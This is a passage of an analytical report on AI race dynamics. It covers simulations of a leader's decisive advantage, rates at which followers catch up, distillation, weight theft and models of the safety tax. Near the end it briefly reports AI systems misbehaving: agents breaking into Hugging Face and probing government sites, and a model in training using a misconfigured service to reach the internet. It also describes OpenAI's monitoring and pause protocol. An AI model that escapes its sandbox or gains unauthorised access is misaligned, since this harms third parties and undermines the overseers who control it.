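Learning now depends on how quickly the leader can turn income into more chips and data centres. With the scenario's values for hardware (λh of −0.15 and μ of 0.05), the left side is 0.010 and the right side is 0.015, so the gap slowly closes. A shortage can therefore protect the follower, but only if the leader is slow to invest. In the flywheel, where μ is 0.1 and λh is −0.2, the sides are 0.09 and 0.02, so the gap widens even with hardware in short supply. Sytsma calls this a hardware moat, because only the richer leader can afford to overcome the shortage.

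The speed of investment in new factories matters less. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays the growth of the income gap without changing whether the technology gap widens. The delay gives a follower more time to catch up, but it does not help one that is falling further behind each year.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these terms, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He varied how long the leader's head start lasted and whether investment responded quickly or slowly, and simulated 20 years in each run.

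The gap closed in about 20% of the runs, whatever the length of the head start. In the others it tended to widen, but where it widened without becoming extreme, the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's after 20 years. Sytsma therefore also counted the runs in which the leader became at least a hundred times as rich as the follower. If the two started out equal, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to get that far ahead in 20 years. If such a leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, it would spend ten times the follower's entire output every year.

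The leader reached this hundredfold gap in 39% of runs with a three-month head start and slow investment, and in 62% of runs with a two-year head start and fast investment. A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed how often the gap closed.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx, meaning that AI progress reinforced the leader's advantage. These runs took about ten years on average to reach that gap. Another 80 depended on reinvestment in hardware, and only two on the flywheel alone. A flywheel tends to run short of hardware as the leader deploys more AI, and the leader's ability to invest then matters more. The simulations therefore confirm that a decisive advantage is possible without an intelligence explosion, but such an advantage rarely becomes extreme within 20 years in this model.

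These gaps are large partly because of the use of logarithms. Each time a logarithmic gap doubles, the ratio between the two economies is squared, so a leader three times as rich becomes nine times as rich and then 81 times as rich. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, the gap would widen in fewer cases, and some gaps that now grow forever would settle at a very large but finite size.

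### Acting after the leader is five times richer

Sytsma next tested whether the follower could have prevented a hundredfold gap by acting late. He restarted each run that had reached that gap from the point where the leader became five times as rich as the follower, and changed the values to represent two kinds of policy.

"Full-stack denial" combines tight controls on advanced chips with limits on the leader's supply chains and construction. It weakens learning by doing, slows the leader's technical progress and makes hardware shortages worse. "Ecosystem containment" is meant to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through technical standards, restrictions on government purchases and lists of trusted suppliers. The table shows the share of runs that no longer reached a hundredfold gap within 20 years, and the average delay in those that still did.

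| Policy and strength | Avoided, with self-reinforcing AI progress | Avoided, without it | Delay with it (years) | Delay without it (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% | 1.3 | 6.9 |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 9.6% | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 14.5% | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% | 0.1 | 1.3 |

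The model's structure explains the large difference between 11.5% and 92.8%. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, while the simulations allow values of up to 0.50. If λx started at 0.30, it would still be 0.24 after the strongest policy, and the leader's technology would keep moving further ahead. Without self-reinforcing progress, the gap depends on a chain of use, learning, income and investment, which the policy can break at several points.

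Timing matters most in the harder case, where AI progress is self-reinforcing. In that case, the follower avoided the extreme outcome about 25% of the time if it imposed strong denial much earlier. Without self-reinforcing progress, strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early dates, though weaker denial became less effective the later it began.

The 92.8% is less encouraging than it looks. It is based on only about 80 runs, the few that reached a hundredfold gap without self-reinforcing progress. Sytsma also changes the values directly, without asking whether the follower could carry out the policy. By then, the follower would have a fifth of the leader's income, and the leader might be able to replace its suppliers, retaliate or offer other countries a better deal. Even a follower that avoided a hundredfold gap could still end up 60 times poorer than the leader.

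### Why these shares are not probabilities

The leader in AI becomes a hundred times as rich as its rival in roughly half of the simulations, but that share depends on which values Sytsma chose to include, so it isn't an estimate of the leader's real chances. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so in five of every eight runs AI progress reinforced the leader's advantage by assumption. He chose those values to explore a wide range of possibilities, and he had no evidence that such progress has a 62.5% chance of happening.

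His counts show how much this matters. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those (about 78%) reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 (about 5%) did. Someone who gave self-reinforcing progress a 10% chance, and kept everything else the same, would therefore expect a hundredfold gap in about 13% of cases instead of 51%.

The upper limit of 0.50 is a rough guess. Sytsma started from an estimate that AI software becomes twice as efficient every six months, and assumed that automated research would make this improvement four times faster. He also assumed that half of the improvement in software would affect the quality of AI across the economy, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed would remain despite copying by the follower. He had some historical evidence for the one-half figure but none for the one-quarter figure. If only a tenth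 remained, the limit would be about 0.2.

He had even less evidence for β and ρ, the feedbacks between use and improvement. He let each vary from 0 to 1 because nothing comparable to AGI has ever existed. He also drew each value independently, although the real values may be related. For example, an economy that gets AI quickly into every factory may also invest heavily in hardware.

### Whether AI progress feeds on itself yet

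Since so much depends on λx, it would help to know whether AI is already improving itself fast enough to sustain an acceleration. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if developers hired no more researchers and bought no more chips. For this to happen, as in Bostrom's account, the speed-up from better AI has to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

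Cunningham and colleagues make a rough calculation using Epoch AI's index of AI ability. For an acceleration to sustain itself, each additional point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has added about 9% since the launch of coding agents. This is well below the threshold, but the figure has been rising, and they do not rule out crossing it soon. They also stress that the data are poor, because companies have not published how much of their research effort goes to people, experiments and running AI, or what share of their technical advances AI produced.

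METR's finding that Anthropic's models had begun to improve almost twice as fast is consistent with this estimate. Anthropic was still adding people and chips, so its progress could accelerate even if it could not keep accelerating without them. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI might get much better at improving AI without improving as much at everything else, in which case the wider economy would benefit less.

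Crossing the 15% threshold would still not show that λx was positive. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress speeds up further AI progress, whereas Sytsma asks whether a lead helps the leader extend it. If every developer could quickly copy every discovery, AI might improve explosively everywhere while the gap between countries shrank. A leader whose advantage reinforced itself could also pull away while AI as a whole improved at a steady pace.

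### How fast a follower copies

A more recent model suggests that Sytsma may have allowed too little copying. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) describes a follower that starts six months behind the leader and advances through its own research and by copying. Copying closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month, which by itself would halve the gap in six and a half months if the leader stood still. As the follower gets closer, it has less left to copy and has to rely more on its own research, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely.

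Copying supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the beginning. Gan took the 12 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and chose the strength of copying to match it, so neither figure is a measurement.

Even so, Gan's catch-up rate is about four times the fastest that Sytsma allows for technology. Sytsma's fastest rate, a λx of −0.30, halves the gap in a little over two years and is based on how quickly research in other industries loses its value. Gan's rate would correspond to a λx of roughly −1.3. However, Gan follows the best AI model in each country, while Sytsma follows technology across a whole economy, which takes longer to change. If followers could copy that quickly across the economy, the gap in the "stable gap" scenario would close even with unlimited hardware, because λx·λz would rise from 0.0225 to about 0.19, well above the scenario's β·ρ of 0.08. In the flywheel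 scenario, where β·ρ is 0.81, the gap would still keep growing.

### What the RAND model leaves out

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace people perfectly in every job. If it could not, a country would gain less from each addition of AI, because it would still need people for the rest of the work. He shows that a decisive advantage would still be possible, but it would probably develop differently and at a different speed. The model also assumes that the feedbacks stay constant for 20 years. In an actual intelligence explosion, researchers might use up the easy improvements after a year or two, and the gap would then stop compounding.

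In the model, both blocs produce a single kind of good and do not trade goods with each other. It therefore leaves out the problem Davidson found hardest, that the leader's own companies would want to sell their technology to the follower. It also leaves out allies for the follower and unexpected discoveries that change the race. It treats the hardware gap as a single number, although a country might have plenty of electricity but no advanced chips, or the reverse.

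The model also assumes that AI always does what its operators want. If the leader had to slow down to keep its systems under control, its lead would shrink in a way the equations don't include. If it failed to control them, the income gap would no longer measure the leader's power.

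## How quickly followers catch up in practice

Sytsma and Gan both had to guess how fast a follower copies, and their guesses differ widely. Researchers can now measure this speed, at least for released models, because AI developers have competed for long enough. The leading American companies usually match one another within weeks or a few months. Chinese developers have taken about seven months on average to catch up, and none has yet led.

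### Turning points into months

The most useful measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of tests into one scale so that people can compare models from different years. A single test soon stops telling good models apart, since the best ones reach the top of most tests within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch AI fixed it by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

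At Epoch AI's trend of about 14 points a year, one point represents a little less than a month of progress. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on 9 November 2026. The trend for that week was 168, so Fable was about five months ahead of the trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, roughly tied the record.

Fable's lead on the index lasted eight days, but both companies had been working for months, so Astra's tie with Fable is evidence that the companies were level all along. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released within ten days of one another.

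Gaps of a few points can also come from the choice of tests. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, in *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, describes how the firm Artificial Analysis revised a similar index three times while the previous pair of flagships competed. Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61, then by 57 to 55, and a week after the first comparison the two were tied at 53, though neither model had changed. The gap also depends on how much computing a model may use. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index at its maximum setting and shares first place one setting lower.

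### Late starters

The table uses Epoch AI's scores to show how far behind several developers were when they released a model. It converts points into months at the trend rate.

| Model | Developer | Released | Score | Highest score by then | Gap (points) | Gap (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | April 2025 | 133.0 | 144.6 | 11.6 | 10 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 146.9 | 147.5 | 0.6 | ½ |
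| Muse Spark | Meta | April 2026 | 152.6 | 158.6 | 6.0 | 5 |
| Inkling-Small | Thinking Machines | July 2026 | 150.2 | 162.5 | 12.3 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | July 2026 | 157.3 | 162.5 | 5.2 | 4 |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | August 2026 | 156.2 | 162.5 | 6.3 | 5 |

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and two years later it had almost caught up with the leading models. By August 2026 it had fallen five months behind. Meta rebuilt its AI team in the summer of 2025, largely by hiring from rivals, and halved its gap within a year. It then stopped gaining, and its August 2026 model was about six months behind. Former OpenAI staff founded Thinking Machines in early 2025. Within a year and a half they had released a model slightly better than GPT-5, which was by then eleven months old.

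A newcomer with experienced staff and a lot of money can therefore get within a year of the leaders in about two years. Closing the last few months of the gap has been much harder, and xAI could not keep up after it had closed them.

### Why estimates of China's lag differ

Every model that has topped the index since 2023 has been American. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average over that period, and the gap varied from four to 14 months. Other recent estimates range from about three to nine months.

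Estimates of the gap differ partly because researchers test different models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government agency, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models and said the gap was widening. The Decoder, in *China is falling behind in the AI race*, suggests that the agency has a political agenda and points to Artificial Analysis, whose figures show a steady gap. But Epoch AI's scores also put V4 Pro, released in April 2026, just below GPT-5, which was then more than eight months old. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot had released four days before V4 Pro, scored slightly higher, and the first American model to beat its score was only five months old. Testing V4 Pro instead of Kimi K2.6 therefore adds more than three months to the estimated gap.

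Many estimates also concern open-weight models, which anyone can download. Most of the best ones are Chinese, but Inkling-Small is American, and some Chinese companies keep their strongest models closed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives an average lag of three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI puts it at four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. At the trend rate, 8 points would be almost seven months. The four-month and seven-month figures probably differ because leaders improve in jumps. An open model that falls between two American releases looks closer if researchers count from the later release, and further away if they measure to today's best model.

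The UK's AI Security Institute estimated the lag for open-weight models at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete. Tom's Hardware reports in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* that the lag is larger for open models small enough to run on one server. Kimi K3 needs 64 or more AI chips in the configuration Mozilla lists, so many people who can download it lack the hardware to run it.

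Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the smallest gap, with the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, which Caixin Global (2026) reported as near parity. The percentage compares ratings on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the ratings as 1,503 and 1,464. Under the usual formula, people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That is a real but small advantage in everyday conversation, and it is little evidence of ability in hacking or AI research, where most users could not judge the answers. Heffernan also mentions a joint US-UK assessment that found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at cyber operations than the latest American models.

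Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, observes that evaluations have consistently placed Chinese models months behind American ones, while commentators keep describing them as catching up. Both descriptions are fair, because Chinese developers catch up with each American model, but by then the Americans have released another.

### Sixteen times the compute for a six-month lead

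The gap in compute is much larger than the gap in models. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images and other evidence that its chips have as much computing power as about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains that China has enough electricity but lacks good chips. Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing with the same power.

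Huawei cannot get enough of the fast memory that AI chips need, and the shortage is unlikely to end soon. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

Comparing the largest sites is useful for judging the largest training runs, but Horinger holds only a small part of China's compute. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China can use the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, including smuggled chips and about a million rented abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that the institute expects the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, with American-designed chips providing about 65% of it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives an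 estimate of about 2.8 million by two separate methods, but treats it as reliable only to within a factor of ten.

The institute estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training. Heffernan reports that, in the institute's analysis, this alone would imply a lead of 13 months, whereas the actual lead is about six and a half. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of compute would add only about three months to the lead. A follower can therefore stay fairly close with far fewer chips, even before it copies anything.

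### What followers learn from leaders

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States so closely. It compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader, and it counts every way of learning from the United States as part of that benefit.

The cheapest way for followers to catch up is to use published ideas. A follower can learn from a blog post that a technique works without paying for the experiments that failed. Leaders can also learn from followers, since Chinese companies publish a good deal of original work on making models more efficient.

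Followers also benefit just from knowing that something can be done. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a source who said that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars. DeepSeek's founder had been considering nuclear fusion and air taxis until he saw ChatGPT and decided that language models were worth the investment. OpenAI's preview of its reasoning model o1 later showed DeepSeek what to aim for. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months after the preview, in January 2025, without having OpenAI's methods. R1 scored higher than the o1 preview had.

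Researchers who change jobs bring unpublished knowledge, including which ideas failed. Anthropic's founders and the staff of Thinking Machines had learned at OpenAI what a newcomer would have had to discover. Such moves are less important between countries, though China has plenty of its own talent. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* notes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees in China and that more of them are staying there to work.

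### Distillation

American companies teach their models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that this now uses more than half of their compute, up from a twentieth in early 2024. Distillation lets a follower skip much of the trial and error by training on the solutions. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

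Anthropic found that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. It credits China's progress to talent, loopholes in export controls and distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic has a commercial interest in blaming distillation, but Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told the Hindustan Times that China's lag could almost double without it. The Institute for Progress thinks distillation closes about half of a 13-month gap. ChinaTalk attributes a similar reduction to all the ways of following a leader combined, so distillation alone would account for less.

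A better test of how much distillation matters is now under way. Anthropic says that new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it does not expect this to last. Tom's Hardware, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports an estimate that China's lag could grow from six months to nine. If the lag stays at six months while the defences hold, distillation mattered less than Anthropic believes. Other factors will affect the result, because the US government has also made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed new models as a result.

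Distillation may be a poor way to take the lead. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, forbade his AI researchers to distil other companies' models. AI Under Heaven reports him saying that distillation would at best keep narrowing the gap with Claude and would hardly ever let ByteDance surpass it. This limit would not reassure a leader worried about its rivals' military power, because a follower only needs to be close enough to resist.

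### Stealing the model itself

A trained model is a large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without paying to train it, and can remove its safeguards. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, which would fit on a portable hard drive.

RAND ranks the security of AI companies on a five-level scale. The Financial Times found OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third level, according to Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026). At that level a company can withstand ordinary criminals but not a determined foreign intelligence service. So a government that believed a rival's next model would decide the balance of power might be able to steal that model soon after the rival trained it.

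Stealing a model's weights would not make the two sides equal, because the thief would still need chips to run the model. The thief also would not learn from the weights how their owner will train the next model. But if AI did most of the research, the thief might be able to use the stolen model to work that out.

### Keeping followers out

A leader can deny followers most of this help if it stops selling its best models. Anthropic has partly done this. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* reports that Anthropic's researchers use Fable and the more restricted Mythos to automate much of their work, while safeguards in Fable stop customers from using it to develop frontier AI. Anthropic hid these safeguards from customers until an outcry led it to disclose them. It said they were meant to keep foreign adversaries from eroding America's lead, but they apply to American rivals too.

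Such secrecy costs money. The Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's measures against distillation might cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue, which would be roughly $1 billion a quarter at the third quarter's rate. A company that didn't sell access to its models at all would lose far more.

Automated research would make a company's secrets easier to keep, as Kokotajlo argued. But it would also concentrate the company's knowledge in its AI systems and their records, so a successful break-in would expose much more of it. At the security level that the Financial Times describes, a leading company could become more vulnerable to a hostile state even while becoming less vulnerable to other companies.

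### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had found them in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies said the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. They saw no immediate threat to the public, but both now plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

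An intelligence service would value such a discovery highly, because it might let one country read what others believe is secret. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that the National Security Agency called the findings a "significant threat". Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had this kind of ability to itself for long. In an earlier case, a British government mathematician secretly devised the method now called RSA in 1973, and three researchers at MIT did not reinvent it until 1977.

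Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had given a public clue in July, when it described how Mythos Preview helped researchers weaken a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and improve an attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. OpenAI may not have needed the clue, because the two companies had similar models and cryptography was an obvious thing to test.

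The case is good evidence that close competitors develop important abilities at about the same time. It is weaker evidence about followers, since no company six months behind has announced anything similar. The two companies have also withheld their methods and exact dates, so outsiders cannot tell whether the discoveries were days or months apart, or whether both companies found the same weaknesses.

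Anthropic and OpenAI evidently expect others to follow. They warn in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked both companies to suspend their cryptographic research. The companies replied in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

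### Catching up when progress is faster

At the past rate of progress, a follower that lags by four months is almost 5 points behind. If progress across the whole frontier sped up as much as METR found it had for Anthropic's models, the same follower would be about 9 points behind.

The lag in months might also change. Some ways of catching up could get faster as AI progress does. A follower can distil each new model as soon as the leader sells it and use the result in its own research. CNAS (2026), a Washington defence think tank, worries that distilled models could help Chinese developers just as AI begins to accelerate AI research. The Chinese company MiniMax already says its M2.7 model helped with its own training. Other ways of catching up, such as hiring a rival's researchers or building chip plants, would probably speed up less.

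The record also comes almost entirely from leaders that sold their best models soon after building them. The closest to an exception is Anthropic's delay in releasing models as capable as Mythos. Kimi K3, the best Chinese model in July, was still about 5 points behind Fable 5, the public version. That is close to the usual lag, so Anthropic's delay of a few months does not seem to have put China much further behind. Withholding models for years while using them to build better AI would be a different case, and no leader has tried it yet.

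Public scores would not reveal such a lead, because Epoch AI can compare only the models it can test. In December 2026, the rest of the world learned about the cryptographic weaknesses only when the US government and the two companies chose to disclose them.

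## How much caution costs in a race

A developer that stops to make its AI safer gives its rivals time to catch up or pull ahead. The speed, money or capability it gives up for safety is often called the safety tax. A safety-focused developer can lose a few weeks and stay close to the leaders, but one that gave up a year while its rivals kept going would probably fall out of the leading group.

In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI published rare figures on its safety measures. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that check each piece of a model's output and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. If staff cannot rule out a serious alarm within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI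 also isolated its research systems more strictly from the internet, at "great cost and delays".

The extra computing that caution requires would, by itself, cause only a short delay. If doubling a developer's compute gains it about three months, as the Institute for Progress's figures suggest, then needing 20% more for the same work would set it back by less than a month. The setback would not grow as long as the extra compute stayed at 20%. Other delays and lost sales are harder to estimate. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out.

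### Racing to the precipice

How much speed a developer is willing to give up for caution depends on the rivals behind it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyzes this relationship in a simple model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety. A team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.5 scores 0.4, so it beats a team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.3, which scores 0.3. The winner's AI has a 50% chance of causing a disaster.

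A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards that team. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows how capable the other is. The leader is ahead by Δ and has chosen safety s. To overtake it, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, so overtaking is worth s − Δ. If the follower lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower. Overtaking is therefore better only if

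s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the follower a reason to overtake. It therefore sets its safety to its lead divided by the enmity (Δ/e), capped at 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the same lead allows a safety of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

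Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their derivation uses only the follower's. A leader can take more precautions if it makes losing less frightening for its rivals, even if its own enmity doesn't change. Aschenbrenner's offer to share the benefits of superintelligence with China would have this effect, if China believed it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries or merging teams.

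### What a late entrant does

Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.9, its only rival has 0.3, and enmity is 1. The lead is 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40%. A new team then enters the race with a capability of 0.7. The leader is now only 0.2 ahead of the next team and cuts its safety to 0.2, which doubles the chance of disaster to 80% even though the newcomer does not win.

A careful developer could do even more harm by taking a narrow lead. If it reached a capability of 1.0, it would be 0.1 ahead of the old leader, and the chance of disaster would be 90%. To bring that chance back down to 40%, it would have to reach 1.5. This is a serious problem for the argument that a careful developer should join the race and take the lead, because in the model good intentions don't make a small lead any safer.

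The result changes if the newcomer is content to let the leader win safely. Armstrong and colleagues did not work out this case, but their reasoning extends to it easily. With the leader's safety at 0.6, the newcomer would have to cut its own safety below 0.4 to win. A newcomer with no enmity would not try, because it would be trading a 60% chance of a good outcome for one below 40%. The leader still needs to worry only about its old rival, and the chance of disaster stays at 40%.

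However, the leader has to believe that the newcomer is content. OpenAI tried to offer this kind of reassurance in 2018, when it promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to AGI. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars in spending commitments would struggle to make such a promise convincing, because it needs to win customers to pay its bills. The model also leaves out some good a newcomer might do, such as publishing safety methods that the leader adopts.

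### More teams and more information

The paper next examines how dangerous such a race is on average. Each team's capability is now a random number between 0 and µ. If µ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, and a team gains little by cutting safety. If µ is small, a team can easily make up for lower capability by taking risks.

The table shows the chance of disaster in races where µ is 2, calculated from the paper's formulas. It covers three cases: no team knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, and every team knows everyone's.

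| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make all of these races more dangerous. Consider two teams that know nothing and have an enmity of 1. If one lowers its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises by about 5 percentage points. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins now carry a 10% risk of disaster, which cancels the gain. With five teams, it would have won only a fifth of the time without lowering its safety, so the added risk matters less to it than the added chance of winning.

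More surprisingly, information can make a team less cautious. A leader that knows a hostile rival is just behind it has to cut its safety sharply, while a team that does not know where it stands cannot tell whether taking a risk would help it win. Armstrong and colleagues think a team could realistically be unaware of its own capability, because AI researchers may know their resources without knowing how hard AI is to build.

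There are exceptions. If µ is 4, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak. When both µ and enmity are low, it can also be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than to know only its own.

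AI companies publish benchmark scores within days of each other, so they are probably closest to the last column of the table, although none can see its rivals' unreleased models. Openness about precautions could still help. The model is about knowledge of capabilities, whereas outside evaluators mainly check how careful a company is, and a company may take fewer risks if it can see that its rivals are being careful too.

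### What later models change

Roussel and colleagues' model of a mutual halt builds on this one. Enmity can already express a disaster that costs a state more than a rival's victory, though they call this an advance. If C is the cost of a disaster and W is the winner's advantage, their payoffs are equivalent to an enmity of W/(1 + C). A state that would lose everything by losing the race (W = 1) and gives a disaster a cost of 4 (C = 4) has an enmity of 0.2. In the older model, a lead of 0.2 would then be enough for complete safety.

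More importantly, each state in the Roussel model either races or pauses, and a leader that pauses can lose to a reckless, less capable rival. In the Armstrong model, the leader gives up just enough safety to stay ahead, so the most capable team always wins. Like the Roussel model, the prisoner's dilemma tables in *Against racing to AGI* treat caution as all or nothing. Governments can choose something in between, and Roussel and colleagues suspect that continuing with more safety work might be rational under very specific conditions.

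Both models imply that a race is most dangerous when the leaders are level. Roussel and colleagues cite two other models in support of this, one by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) and one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (RAND, 2026). Roussel and colleagues also expect that a halt would be harder with more countries, and easier if states were less sure how far ahead or behind they were. They base these conjectures on the Armstrong results and do not test them in their own model.

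Both models end when someone wins, but a state that lost the race might go on to build a superintelligence of its own. A careful winner would then have gained only a delay, unless it could persuade or force everyone else to be careful too.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

The models assume that precautions slow a developer down, but they provide no way to measure by how much. OpenAI supplied some evidence on 18 August 2026, when it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it ran smaller ones to test its safeguards.

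On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training used a misconfigured network service to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which summarises OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. It was the company's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Reuters reported during the pause that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

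None of this left OpenAI visibly behind. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November and roughly tied with Anthropic's best model. It arrived two to seven weeks later than the shelved model would have, depending on when in October OpenAI had meant to release that model.

The two pauses lasted 25 days in total. At the usual pace, AI gains about one point on Epoch AI's index in that time. That is too little to detect, because the choice of tests alone can change a gap by several points. OpenAI might have been slightly ahead in November if it had not paused. OpenAI writes in *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause had a real competitive cost.

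A two-week pause may also set a company back by less than two weeks, because some work continues. OpenAI kept running smaller experiments in August, and it moved safety research to its new, more secure systems first. So the episode is good evidence that a leading company can stop for a few weeks and stay in the leading group. It doesn't show that a six-month pause would be equally harmless, because OpenAI could not have filled six months with small experiments and plans for the next run.

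Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw no need for a similar pause at the time and said its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. Sam Altman had admitted that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". If Anthropic was right about its own models, its earlier safety work had saved it from a later interruption. Both the Armstrong and Roussel models leave out this benefit.

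### Delays of months

The best-known longer delay is Anthropic's decision to hold back models as capable as Mythos for about four months. A company that delays a release loses customers and revenue, but it can still use the model in its own research, so its next model may arrive on time. If it delays training instead, it also delays every later model that would have built on the result.

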